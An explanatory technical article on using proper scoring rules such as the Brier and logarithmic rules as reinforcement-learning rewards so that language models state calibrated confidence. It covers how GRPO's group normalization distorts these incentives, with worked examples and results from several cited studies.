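# Proper scoring rules as training rewards for calibrated confidence and effort in language models

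## What a proper scoring rule is and how it becomes a training reward

A proper scoring rule is a formula that scores a probability forecast against the actual outcome, so that a forecaster gets the highest score on average by reporting the true probability. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and statisticians and economists later developed its theory. In the last few years, AI researchers have begun using these rules as rewards for training large language models. The model answers a question and states the probability that its answer is right. A program checks the answer, and the scoring rule calculates a reward from the stated probability and whether the answer was right. Training then makes highly rewarded responses more common.

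Models without such training often state confidence that is too high. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by models from six laboratories, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. The accuracy of Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to its stated confidence on clean inputs, but the model was mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried in the input. If stated confidence were reliable, software could use it to decide when to send a question to a stronger model, ask a person to review the answer, or use more computation.

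### Stated confidence and success probability

The success probability, p, is the probability that the model's answer is correct. The stated confidence, c, is the number between 0 and 1 that the model gives as its estimate of p. Researchers usually obtain c by asking the model for it. For example, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15 leading models, asked for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100 on each multiple-choice question, then divided the probability by 100.

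For training purposes, p can be thought of as the share of questions the model answers correctly within a large set that it cannot tell apart. If it answers 70% of them correctly, p is 0.7 for each. Once an answer is written, its probability of being right is in one sense already 0 or 1, but *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain about which it is.

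Stated confidence is also different from the probabilities inside the model. A language model produces text in small units called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities can also be used to measure confidence, but they may not match the confidence the model states. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two on the same questions and found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher on average. Gemma-3-4B, a small model that answered only 16% of the questions correctly, had a large calibration error based on its token probabilities and an even larger one based on its stated confidence.

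### Three rules, written as rewards

With only two outcomes, right and wrong, any reward for stated confidence consists of two functions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, write it as a pair (f, g): the model receives f(c) for a correct answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) for a wrong one. Its expected reward is then

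E(c, p) = p·f(c) + (1 − p)·g(c).

The rule is proper if, for every p, no report earns more than c = p. It is strictly proper if every other report earns less. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines both terms for forecasts of any kind. The definitions here are for a single yes-or-no event.

Three strictly proper rules recur in the literature. Some papers print them as losses to minimize; as rewards to maximize they read as follows.

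| Rule | f(c), answer correct | g(c), answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brier (quadratic) | −(1 − c)² | −c² |
| Logarithmic | ln c | ln(1 − c) |
| Spherical | c / √(c² + (1 − c)²) | (1 − c) / √(c² + (1 − c)²) |

The proof for the Brier rule takes two lines:

E(c, p) = −p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −p + 2pc − c²

= −(c − p)² − p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on c, and it is zero at c = p and negative everywhere else. The second term, p(1 − p), is the loss due to real uncertainty about the answer, and it is largest at p = 0.5.

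Suppose a model answers some class of questions correctly with probability p = 0.7. The table gives its expected reward for an underconfident, an accurate and an overconfident report.

| Report | Brier: expected reward | Brier: cost of misreport | Log: expected reward | Log: cost of misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.250 | 0.040 | −0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.70 | −0.210 | 0 | −0.611 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −0.294 | 0.084 | −1.389 | 0.778 |

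Both rules give the highest expected score for reporting 0.70, but they penalize errors differently. Under the Brier rule, reporting 0.99 lowers the expected score about twice as much as reporting 0.50. Under the log rule, it lowers the score more than nine times as much. The difference comes from the 30% of cases where the answer is wrong. In those cases, a report of 0.99 scores ln 0.01, or −4.6, under the log rule and −0.98 under the Brier rule. The Brier score can never fall below −1, while the log score for a wrong answer, ln(1 − c), falls without limit as c approaches 1. The spherical rule is milder still toward overconfidence. In this example, reporting 0.50 lowers its expected score by 0.054, and reporting 0.99 lowers it by 0.059.

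A reward equal to minus the distance between the confidence c and the outcome is not proper, although squaring the distance makes it so. Without the square, the reward is −(1 − c) for a correct answer and −c for a wrong one. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is −p + c(2p − 1), which rises steadily with c whenever p is above one half. A model with p = 0.7 would average −0.42 by reporting 0.7 and −0.30 by reporting 1, so training on this reward would teach it to claim certainty.

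The problem that these rules solve is an old one. Working at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems led forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", and proposed his score as one that could not influence them in an undesirable way. His illustration used ten forecasts of rain, with rain on three of the ten days. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, where lower is better. A forecaster who had said 30% every day would have scored 0.42, and one who had said 20% every day 0.44. (Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice those of the version now in common use.)

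Language models were trained with the log rule well before anyone asked them to state their confidence. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that the loss in ordinary training on text is the logarithmic score of the observed text. The log rule was used almost exclusively because it is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability of what occurred. Other rules need the whole distribution, and the number of possible texts is astronomically large. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring one token at a time. The problem doesn't arise with a stated confidence, because c fixes the probability of both outcomes, so a designer can choose any proper rule without extra computation.

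### The convex function behind every rule

The three rules are members of an infinite family, and there is a simple recipe for the family. Take any convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. Write G′ for its slope. Then set

S(c, 1) = G(c) + (1 − c)·G′(c) for a correct answer,

S(c, 0) = G(c) − c·G′(c) for a wrong one.

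These are the f and g of a proper rule. If G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches, the rule is strictly proper. To see why, average the two payments with weights p and 1 − p:

E(c, p) = G(c) + (p − c)·G′(c).

The right-hand side is the tangent to the curve G at the point c, read off at p. A convex curve lies on or above all its tangents, so the expected reward can never exceed G(p), and the report c = p attains it. The best expected reward, E(p), is therefore G(p) itself. The cost of a misreport is the gap between the curve and the tangent:

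cost = G(p) − G(c) − (p − c)·G′(c).

For the Brier rule, G(p) = −p(1 − p), and its slope is 2p − 1. A report of 0.99 selects the tangent at p = 0.99, where the curve has height −0.0099 and slope 0.98. At p = 0.7, the height of that tangent is −0.0099 − 0.29 × 0.98 ≈ −0.294, the figure in the table above, while the height of the curve is −0.21.

The recipe also produces every well-behaved proper rule. For a fixed report c, expected reward is a straight line when plotted against p. Under a proper rule, the best expected reward at each p is the maximum over these lines, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex.

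For the log rule, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and for the spherical rule, G(p) = √(p² + (1 − p)²). Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, rescale the same curves to run between 0 and 1, which helps in comparing rules because scaling up any reward makes it look stronger. Apart from scale, the rules differ in where their curves bend most. For small errors, a misreport lowers the expected reward by roughly half the curvature of G times (c − p)². The Brier curve has curvature 2 everywhere, so an error of a given size lowers the expected reward by the same amount at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.95. The log curve has curvature 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.99. The spherical curve's curvature is highest in the middle, at about 2.8, and falls to 1 at the ends.

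Adding a constant to f or g adds only a linear term to G and doesn't change how much expected reward a misreport loses. A designer can therefore give extra reward for correct answers in training without changing the incentive to report c = p.

The representation took half a century to reach its present form. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), a review, credits the general characterization for finitely many outcomes to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, better known as a founder of artificial intelligence. Leonard Savage developed the theory further in 1971 as part of the foundations of subjective probability, and Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous and more general theorem. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled imagining a weatherman whose client pays him according to the probabilities he states and the weather that follows. The client wants the weatherman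 to give honest probabilities and to run costly experiments that would improve them. McCarthy added that a colleague, Gleason, had found an error in the paper affecting the case of two possible weathers. Right and wrong answers are also a two-outcome case, which Gneiting and Raftery treat separately with the pair of formulas above.

### Calibration, discrimination and how to measure them

Calibration and discrimination are two separate measures of how good stated confidence is. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 0.8 confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

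A model can be good at one of calibration and separating right answers from wrong ones, but bad at the other. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get five right. Model A states 0.5 confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Model B states 0.9 on the five it gets right and 0.8 on the five it gets wrong. It is badly overconfident, but someone who knew to set a threshold at 0.85 could separate its right answers from its wrong ones without error.

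Three measures appear in nearly every experiment.

- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Zero is perfect. Model A has an ECE of 0. With ten equal bins, Model B's is 0.45.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. It ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. Chance level is 0.5, Model A's value, and Model B reaches the maximum of 1.
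- The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is the Brier reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Model A scores 0.25 and Model B 0.325.

A known weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. Putting all of Model B's answers into a single bin lowers its ECE from 0.45 to 0.35. The Brier score needs no bins, but it mixes calibration with other properties. If a share a of the answers at confidence c is correct, their average squared error is (c − a)² + a(1 − a), by the algebra of the two-line proof. The first term is miscalibration. The second shrinks as the confidence levels better separate right answers from wrong ones, and also as the model gets more questions right.

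Differences between models' ConfidenceBench scores partly reflect accuracy, although ffrench-Constant and colleagues present the scores as a measure of calibration. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models they tested did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. The Gemini model had the highest accuracy, 82.7%. If it had stated 82.7% confidence on every question, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall and scored 0.143, so its confidence must carry some information about which answers are right.

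*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of discrimination without calibration in research mathematics. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and stated a probability for each before attempting it. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, the average stated probability was 0.617, but the model solved only nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always stating 0.5, yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated 0.75 or higher and five of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to start with the highest-rated problems. Nine successes are few, some of the problems were related, and the forecasts concern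 future attempts rather than finished answers, but the calibration gap is far too large for these limitations to explain.

### Training on correctness alone

Language models usually learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, each response receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the higher-reward ones more likely. For mathematics, programming and factual questions with known answers, the standard is a correctness reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Practitioners call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

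Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO works in four steps.

1. The model produces a group of responses to the same question. DeepSeekMath used 64.
2. Each response receives a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
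4. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once.

An earlier algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO doesn't need this model because it uses the group's average reward as the baseline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that a response's advantage depends entirely on its value relative to other responses to the same prompt. If every response in a group gets the same reward, all their advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to learning, which *RePO* (2025) lists among GRPO's limitations. The method works well for accuracy. In DeepSeekMath, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to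 88.2% on grade-school problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems.

The correctness reward has two side effects that follow directly from its form. The first is that it encourages guessing. An answer with success probability p receives an average reward of p, and "I don't know" receives 0, so even a guess with a 2% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than declining to answer. If 64 responses to a hard question include 3 correct guesses, 51 wrong answers and 10 refusals, each correct guess receives an advantage of about +4.5, while the wrong answers and refusals all receive the same −0.22. Declining can never score above the group average, so training never favors it. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also identifies the incentive to guess as a key limitation of the method.

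The second is that stated confidence goes untrained. As a reward pair, correctness is f(c) = 1 and g(c) = 0 for every c, so the expected reward is p whatever confidence the model reports. In the convex-function picture, G(p) = p is a straight line that coincides with all its tangents, so misreporting never lowers the expected reward. Sources agree that this reward is not strictly proper and cannot favor an accurate number over an inaccurate one, but they classify it differently. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) denies that it is a proper scoring rule and expects overconfident models from it, while Tan and colleagues class it as weakly proper, since no report beats c = p. If a model writes its confidence after its answer, the number cannot affect the reward, and GRPO's upward and downward updates to it cancel on average. The final number is a by-product of everything else that changes in training.

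Damani and colleagues measured that by-product by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a correctness reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They asked for confidence only at evaluation. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, as one would expect from a model that claims near-certainty on every question and is wrong 37% of the time. The ECE was worse before training, at 0.53, but only because the untrained model was wrong more often. On six other datasets, where training barely changed accuracy, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

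In the second step of GRPO, a proper scoring rule can replace the correctness reward or be added to it. The rest of the procedure can stay the same. Since the model writes its confidence as ordinary text, the update adjusts the number in the same way as any other token. Tan and colleagues show that when confidence is stated in whole percentages, well-behaved rules give the model an incentive to report the value just below p or just above it.

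The table follows four responses to a single question through the calculation, once with the correctness reward and once with the Brier rule alone.

| Response | Correctness reward | Advantage | Brier reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, c = 0.9 | 1 | +1.00 | −0.01 | +0.81 |
| Correct, c = 0.6 | 1 | +1.00 | −0.16 | +0.34 |
| Wrong, c = 0.9 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.81 | −1.71 |
| Wrong, c = 0.3 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

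The correctness reward ignores the confidence column. The Brier rule corrects the confident error by far the most strongly, as intended. But it also gives the wrong answer at 0.3 a higher reward than the correct answer at 0.6, and training will make that wrong answer more likely. This can happen because a language model produces both the forecast and the answer being forecast, whereas Brier's forecasters could not change the weather.

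## How the training algorithm changes what the rule rewards

A proof that a scoring rule is proper assumes a forecaster who maximizes expected reward. Training instead updates a language model using advantages, which the algorithm computes from the rewards. If this computation distorts the rewards, training can push stated confidence away from p even under a strictly proper rule. In GRPO, the main distortion comes from group normalization, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

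### What group normalization cancels

Suppose the rewards in a group take only two values, H and L, with H the higher, and a share s of the responses receives H. The average reward is sH + (1 − s)L, and the standard deviation is (H − L)·√(s(1 − s)). A response with reward H lies (1 − s)(H − L) above the average, and a response with reward L lies s(H − L) below it. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

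advantage of H = √((1 − s)/s),

advantage of L = −√(s/(1 − s)).

The reward values cancel, leaving only the share s. Making the penalty for a wrong answer nine times as large therefore changes nothing in such a group. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, used this result to explain why an earlier attempt to make a model more cautious under higher penalties had failed. Their method, RLEC, omits the division.

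Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer either −1 or −9. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if p is above 0.5 with the penalty of 1, or above 0.9 with the penalty of 9. The table gives the advantages in two groups of eight responses.

| Group | Response | Penalty 1, normalized | Penalty 9, normalized | Penalty 1, no division | Penalty 9, no division |
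|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 correct, 2 wrong | Correct | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.50 | +2.50 |
| | Wrong | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.50 | −7.50 |
| 5 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | Correct | +0.73 | +0.61 | +0.63 | +2.63 |
| | Wrong | −1.60 | −1.73 | −1.38 | −7.38 |
| | Abstention | −0.44 | +0.38 | −0.38 | +1.63 |

In the group without an abstention, the two penalties have the same effect after normalization. In the other group, five of the seven attempted answers were right, a rate of 0.71, so the smaller penalty discourages abstaining and the larger one encourages it. But such groups were rare in He and colleagues' training runs, and they became rarer as training went on. Most groups contained only one or two reward values.

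A scoring rule for stated confidence usually produces more than two reward values, so normalization preserves some differences in size within a group, but it removes those between groups. If two values occur equally often, a group with Brier rewards of −0.01 and −0.04 yields the same advantages, +1 and −1, as a group with rewards of −0.25 and −0.81. Normalization therefore shrinks the large losses from confident errors, which give a forecaster the incentive to report confidence honestly, to the size of trivial losses.

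### Overconfidence about chance outcomes

The damage is greatest when all responses in a group share one outcome. This happens in forecasting, where the model estimates the probability of an event that then occurs or doesn't. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and half the responses give 0.7 while the other half give 0.9. The table shows the results for the overconfident report of 0.9 under the Brier rule.

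| Outcome | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9, no division | Advantage of 0.9, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event occurs (70%) | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
| Event does not occur (30%) | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
| Average | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the rare large loss outweighs the frequent small gain, so training favors 0.7. Dividing makes the gain and loss the same size, so the more frequent gain outweighs the loss.

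The Brier rule isn't special in this respect. Take any strictly proper rule with a smooth convex function G. Near a report c, the payment if the event occurs rises with c at the rate (1 − c)·G″(c), where G″ is the curvature of G. The payment if it does not occur falls at the rate c·G″(c). Weighted by p and 1 − p, the two rates cancel at c = p. Now let the responses scatter narrowly around c with standard deviation d. In groups where the event occurs, the rewards have a standard deviation of about (1 − c)·G″(c)·d, and in the other groups about c·G″(c)·d. Division turns the two rates into 1/d and −1/d, so the average push on the stated confidence is

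p/d − (1 − p)/d = (2p − 1)/d.

This push does not depend on c, so it does not vanish at c = p. It is upward when p is above one half and downward when p is below. Apart from the factor 1/d, it equals the slope of the absolute-distance reward, which rewards a model for claiming certainty. So, to a first approximation, normalization turns every smooth, strictly proper rule into the same improper rule.

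In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) observed this drift in training. They used the log rule and compared GRPO with three alternatives: GRPO without the division, PPO, and RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group but does not divide. Their simpler experiment had 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with a randomly drawn rate of "yes". In place of a language model, they trained a table of adjustable probabilities for 99 possible forecasts, from 0.01 to 0.99. In the other experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, estimated the chance that suppressing a given gene in a cell would have a strong effect on a given pattern of gene activity. The outcomes came from laboratory data, and the model was tested on genes that it had not seen suppressed in training.

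| Algorithm | Synthetic data: ECE | Synthetic data: AUROC | Gene experiment: ECE | Gene experiment: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the synthetic data, GRPO trained the model to give the lowest available forecast wherever the true rate was below one half and the highest wherever it was above. If true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that behavior alone produces an ECE of about 0.24, almost exactly the measured value. Accuracy, with forecasts above 0.5 counted as "yes", was 0.75 under all four algorithms, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the problem. Changing how strictly the algorithm limits each update made no difference. In the gene experiment, the reward on validation data began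 to fall early in the GRPO run, and Bereket and Leskovec evaluated a late version of the model to see where training led. A developer who stopped early would have got a better model than the one in the table.

The paper also derives the bias. Without the division, the expected advantage for a group of n responses is the true advantage times (n − 1)/n, so it points in the right direction. With the division, the two outcomes receive different weights that depend on the model's current forecasts. In simulations, the error grew as the forecasts became more extreme, so the process reinforces itself. For the Brier rule, the paper simulates only the advantages, without training a model, and finds a similar pattern.

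In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier rule to train a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast news events. The training set had 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with news headlines from before each forecast date. The model saw each question once, in chronological order. After training with standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the share was 7.9%. Extreme forecasts are sometimes justified, but the model also gave them when its own reasoning left room for doubt. In one response, it reasoned that the probability was 100% "unless I'm missing something".

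The versions without normalization were better calibrated than the starting model. On 1,265 later questions, GRPO without normalization, trained on an additional 100,000 generated questions, reached a Brier score of 0.192 and an ECE of 0.054. The starting model had 0.215 and 0.089, OpenAI's o1 had 0.202 and 0.093, and market prices had 0.151 and 0.043. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) later used GRPO with a Brier reward to train an agent that searches for its own evidence, and calibration improved by 30–40%. That figure compares the agent before and after training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of normalization.

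These results apply only partly to question answering. When a model gives different answers to the same question, its group contains both correct and wrong responses. All their rewards are divided by the same standard deviation, which preserves the rule's balance between f and g. In a large group, normalization only changes how much the question counts relative to others. But if the model gives the same answer in every response, the whole group shares one outcome, as in forecasting. A model that is right on 70% of such questions, and cannot tell which ones, is therefore also pushed toward certainty.

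### The case for keeping normalization

Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that normalization stabilizes updates. When they trained a model without it, some responses switched between English and Chinese or broke into ungrammatical fragments, so they added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign-language text and missing explanations. In a run with these penalties on the larger training set, such failures were less common, and 13.1% of the forecasts were extreme.

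Unbounded penalties make the problem worse. To set a risk threshold of t, a designer can penalize a wrong answer by t/(1 − t), which is 9 at t = 0.9 and 99 at t = 0.99. According to He and colleagues, without normalization, groups with high thresholds can dominate the gradient and make it fluctuate sharply. The researchers therefore had to rescale the rewards as well. The Brier score is less risky because it is bounded, and Turtel and colleagues give this as a reason their training could do without the division. Under the log rule, Bereket and Leskovec kept losses finite by restricting forecasts to between 1% and 99%.

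For a correctness reward, normalization also amplifies rare successes. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 with division by the standard deviation and +0.88 without it. A developer who wants the model to learn hard problems may welcome this. Others regard it as a bias. Bereket and Leskovec cite Dr. GRPO, an earlier variant that drops the division because it weights questions by difficulty.

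A compromise is to divide by a standard deviation computed over many questions. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026), which trains biomedical text encoders to output probabilities, describes a recipe that uses the standard deviation of each training batch. Since the same number divides the rewards for both outcomes, large losses stay large relative to small gains. For forecasting, the evidence favors using a bounded rule and not dividing by each group's standard deviation. None of these experiments shows that normalization is harmful when the reward is for correctness alone.

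### One reward for reasoning and confidence

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a single reward for reasoning and confidence can discourage sound reasoning or reinforce faulty reasoning. Damani and colleagues use such a reward in RLCR, which adds the Brier rule to the correctness reward. Suppose all four responses in a group are correct, three with a confidence of 0.9 and one with 0.3. The first three each receive a reward of 0.99 and the fourth receives 0.51, which gives the fourth an advantage of −1.73. The update makes its reasoning less likely, although that reasoning led to the right answer. If all four are instead wrong, three with a confidence of 0.9 and one with 0.1, the response with 0.1 receives an advantage of +1.73, and its faulty reasoning becomes more likely.

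The mixed signals are mainly noise, which slows learning, but much of it should average out over many samples. A model that reports c = p under RLCR receives an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so training still rewards reasoning that leads to more correct answers.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that, for an overconfident model, the direction that raises accuracy conflicts with the direction that improves calibration. They argue that correct answers tend to carry higher confidence, so making them more likely also raises average confidence, which is already too high. But their derivation treats accuracy as a fixed target, and so omits that higher accuracy narrows the gap between the model's confidence and its performance. If the calibration loss is the square of this gap, including the effect makes the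 inner product of the two directions proportional to the gap times the difference between the variance of correctness and the covariance of correctness with confidence. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the covariance cannot exceed the variance, and the two directions do not conflict. The case for separating the rewards therefore depends on the noise and the experiments.

Their method, DCPO, separates them as follows.

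1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence.
2. The reasoning and answer receive the correctness reward.
3. The confidence receives minus its distance from a target, which is the average of the response's own correctness (0 or 1) and the share of correct responses in the group.
4. The algorithm normalizes each reward separately and applies it only to its own tokens.

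The algorithm does not apply the correctness reward to the confidence tokens or the confidence reward to the reasoning tokens. Including the group's share of correct responses in the confidence target makes it less noisy than a target based only on whether a single response is correct.

The confidence reward is not proper, however, because it penalizes the absolute distance between the reported confidence and the target. Take a large group in which 70% of the responses are correct and the model can't tell which. The target is 0.85 for a correct response and 0.35 for a wrong one. A report of 0.7 receives an average reward of −0.21, while a report of 0.85 receives −0.15. Below one half, the reward favors reports that are too low. If 30% of the responses are correct, the best report is 0.15. Squaring the distance would make the true rate the best report, since the average target equals that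 rate. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to the right confidence under a strictly proper rule, but their theorem does not cover the absolute distance they used.

In their ablations, removing the separation lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points and raised the ECE from 0.128 to 0.258. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 58.7% when the target kept only the response's own correctness, and the ECE rose to 0.209 when it kept only the group's share. The rise in ECE makes sense because a target shared by the whole group can't train a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

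Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep a single reward for the whole response and ask the model for a second number, its confidence r that the reasoning is sound. With their default weights, the reward is

1 − (1 − c)² − 0.4(c − r)² for a correct answer,

−c² − 0.15r² for a wrong one.

The extra terms discourage high confidence in an answer when the model doubts the reasoning behind it, and they add a penalty for high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. No program checks the reasoning itself, so there is no separate correctness label to score r against.

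This reward isn't proper either, though the error is small. Choosing r to maximize the expected reward and then solving for c gives

c = p/(1 + K), with K = ab/(a + b), a = 0.4p and b = 0.15(1 − p).

The best report is about 0.47 when p is 0.5, 0.67 when p is 0.7, and 0.89 when p is 0.9. The method therefore rewards slight underconfidence, whereas DCPO rewards exaggeration in both directions. Removing either extra term makes K zero and c = p optimal again, because the model can then set r without losing reward, to c if the penalty on errors is removed or to 0 if the term for correct answers is removed.

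Both papers used RLCR as a baseline and trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, so their results can be compared. The comparison is only rough because the training problems and tests differed.

| Source | Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, five mathematics tests | Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| | RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| | DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Lee and Lee, six mathematics tests | Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 |
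| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 |

Most of the gain in calibration comes from adding the Brier rule at all, and the refinements improve these averages by about 0.01. DCPO's advantage is in accuracy. The model that Ma and colleagues trained on correctness alone reached 60.4% accuracy when they didn't ask it to state a confidence, so DCPO roughly preserves the accuracy of ordinary training, while RLCR loses about four points. In Lee and Lee's experiments with the same base model, RLCR lost only 0.6 points. How much accuracy is lost with a shared reward evidently depends on details of the training setup.

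RL-ARC does better on unfamiliar material. On six tests of general reasoning and factual knowledge, its ECE with Qwen3-8B was 0.17, against 0.22 for RLCR and 0.48 for correctness alone. With the older Qwen2.5-7B, its ECE was 0.16, against 0.20 for RLCR, but both methods had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. Lee and Lee also randomly shuffled Qwen2.5-7B's confidence values among its answers. On mathematics, this raised the ECE only from 0.18 to 0.19, still below RLCR's 0.22, so most of the gain over RLCR came from a better overall spread of confidence values rather than from matching them to the right answers. On the unfamiliar tests, shuffling raised the ECE from 0.16 to 0.19, which removed most of the gain.

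The penalty on wrong answers accounts for the better calibration on those tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and Lee obtained an ECE of 0.15 using this penalty alone and 0.20 using neither term. Yet in theory the penalty leaves the best answer confidence unchanged, because the model could report r = 0. A plausible explanation is that the model moves its two numbers together, so a penalty on one also lowers the other. If so, the gain depends on the model not fully optimizing its reward.

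### Training on option probabilities

Some models choose from a fixed list of options and output a probability for each without writing any text. *Narrow Decision Models* describes such a system for routing legal documents. Training then adjusts the probabilities directly and doesn't have to assign credit to reasoning tokens.

Reinforcement learning can still do the job. The model samples one option, a, with probability qₐ. The reward is yₐ − qₐ, where yₐ is 1 if the option is correct and 0 otherwise. If the model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second is correct, sampling them earns −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1. The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, multiplies the reward by the gradient of the logarithm of the sampled option's probability. Since qₐ times the gradient of ln qₐ is the gradient of qₐ, written ∇qₐ, the expected update is

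Σ qₐ(yₐ − qₐ)∇ln qₐ = Σ (yₐ − qₐ)∇qₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (qₐ − yₐ)².

*Narrow Decision Models* credits the observation to an open reimplementation of a commercial decision model. The last sum is the Brier score over all options, so the model's average update is the same as if it were trained on half of that score.

The reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose there are two options and the first is correct 70% of the time. If a model gives the first option probability q, its average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)², which is highest at q = 0.6. REINFORCE still leads to 0.7, because its update treats the reward as fixed even though the reward depends on q. An algorithm that also differentiated through the reward would lead to 0.6, making the model underconfident. The gradient estimate therefore makes an improper reward produce calibrated probabilities, whereas under group normalization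 it prevents a proper reward from doing so.

*Narrow Decision Models* recommends training directly on a scoring rule when the correct option is known, because this has the same optimum as reinforcement learning and avoids the noise of sampling. Reinforcement learning is useful when the system gets feedback only on whether its own choice was right. For example, a system that sends a document to the wrong department may never learn which department was right.

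*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) compared the two approaches on 10,027 test decisions. One version of the model trained throughout on the sum of the log and Brier losses, and the other switched to reinforcement learning after 200 steps. Accuracy was 72.0% with direct training and 71.7% with reinforcement learning. The ECE was 0.093 with direct training and 0.076 with reinforcement learning, a difference not much larger than the variation among three training runs. When the evidence was missing, the version with reinforcement learning gave a firm answer in 21.6% of cases, compared with 17.5% for the directly trained version.

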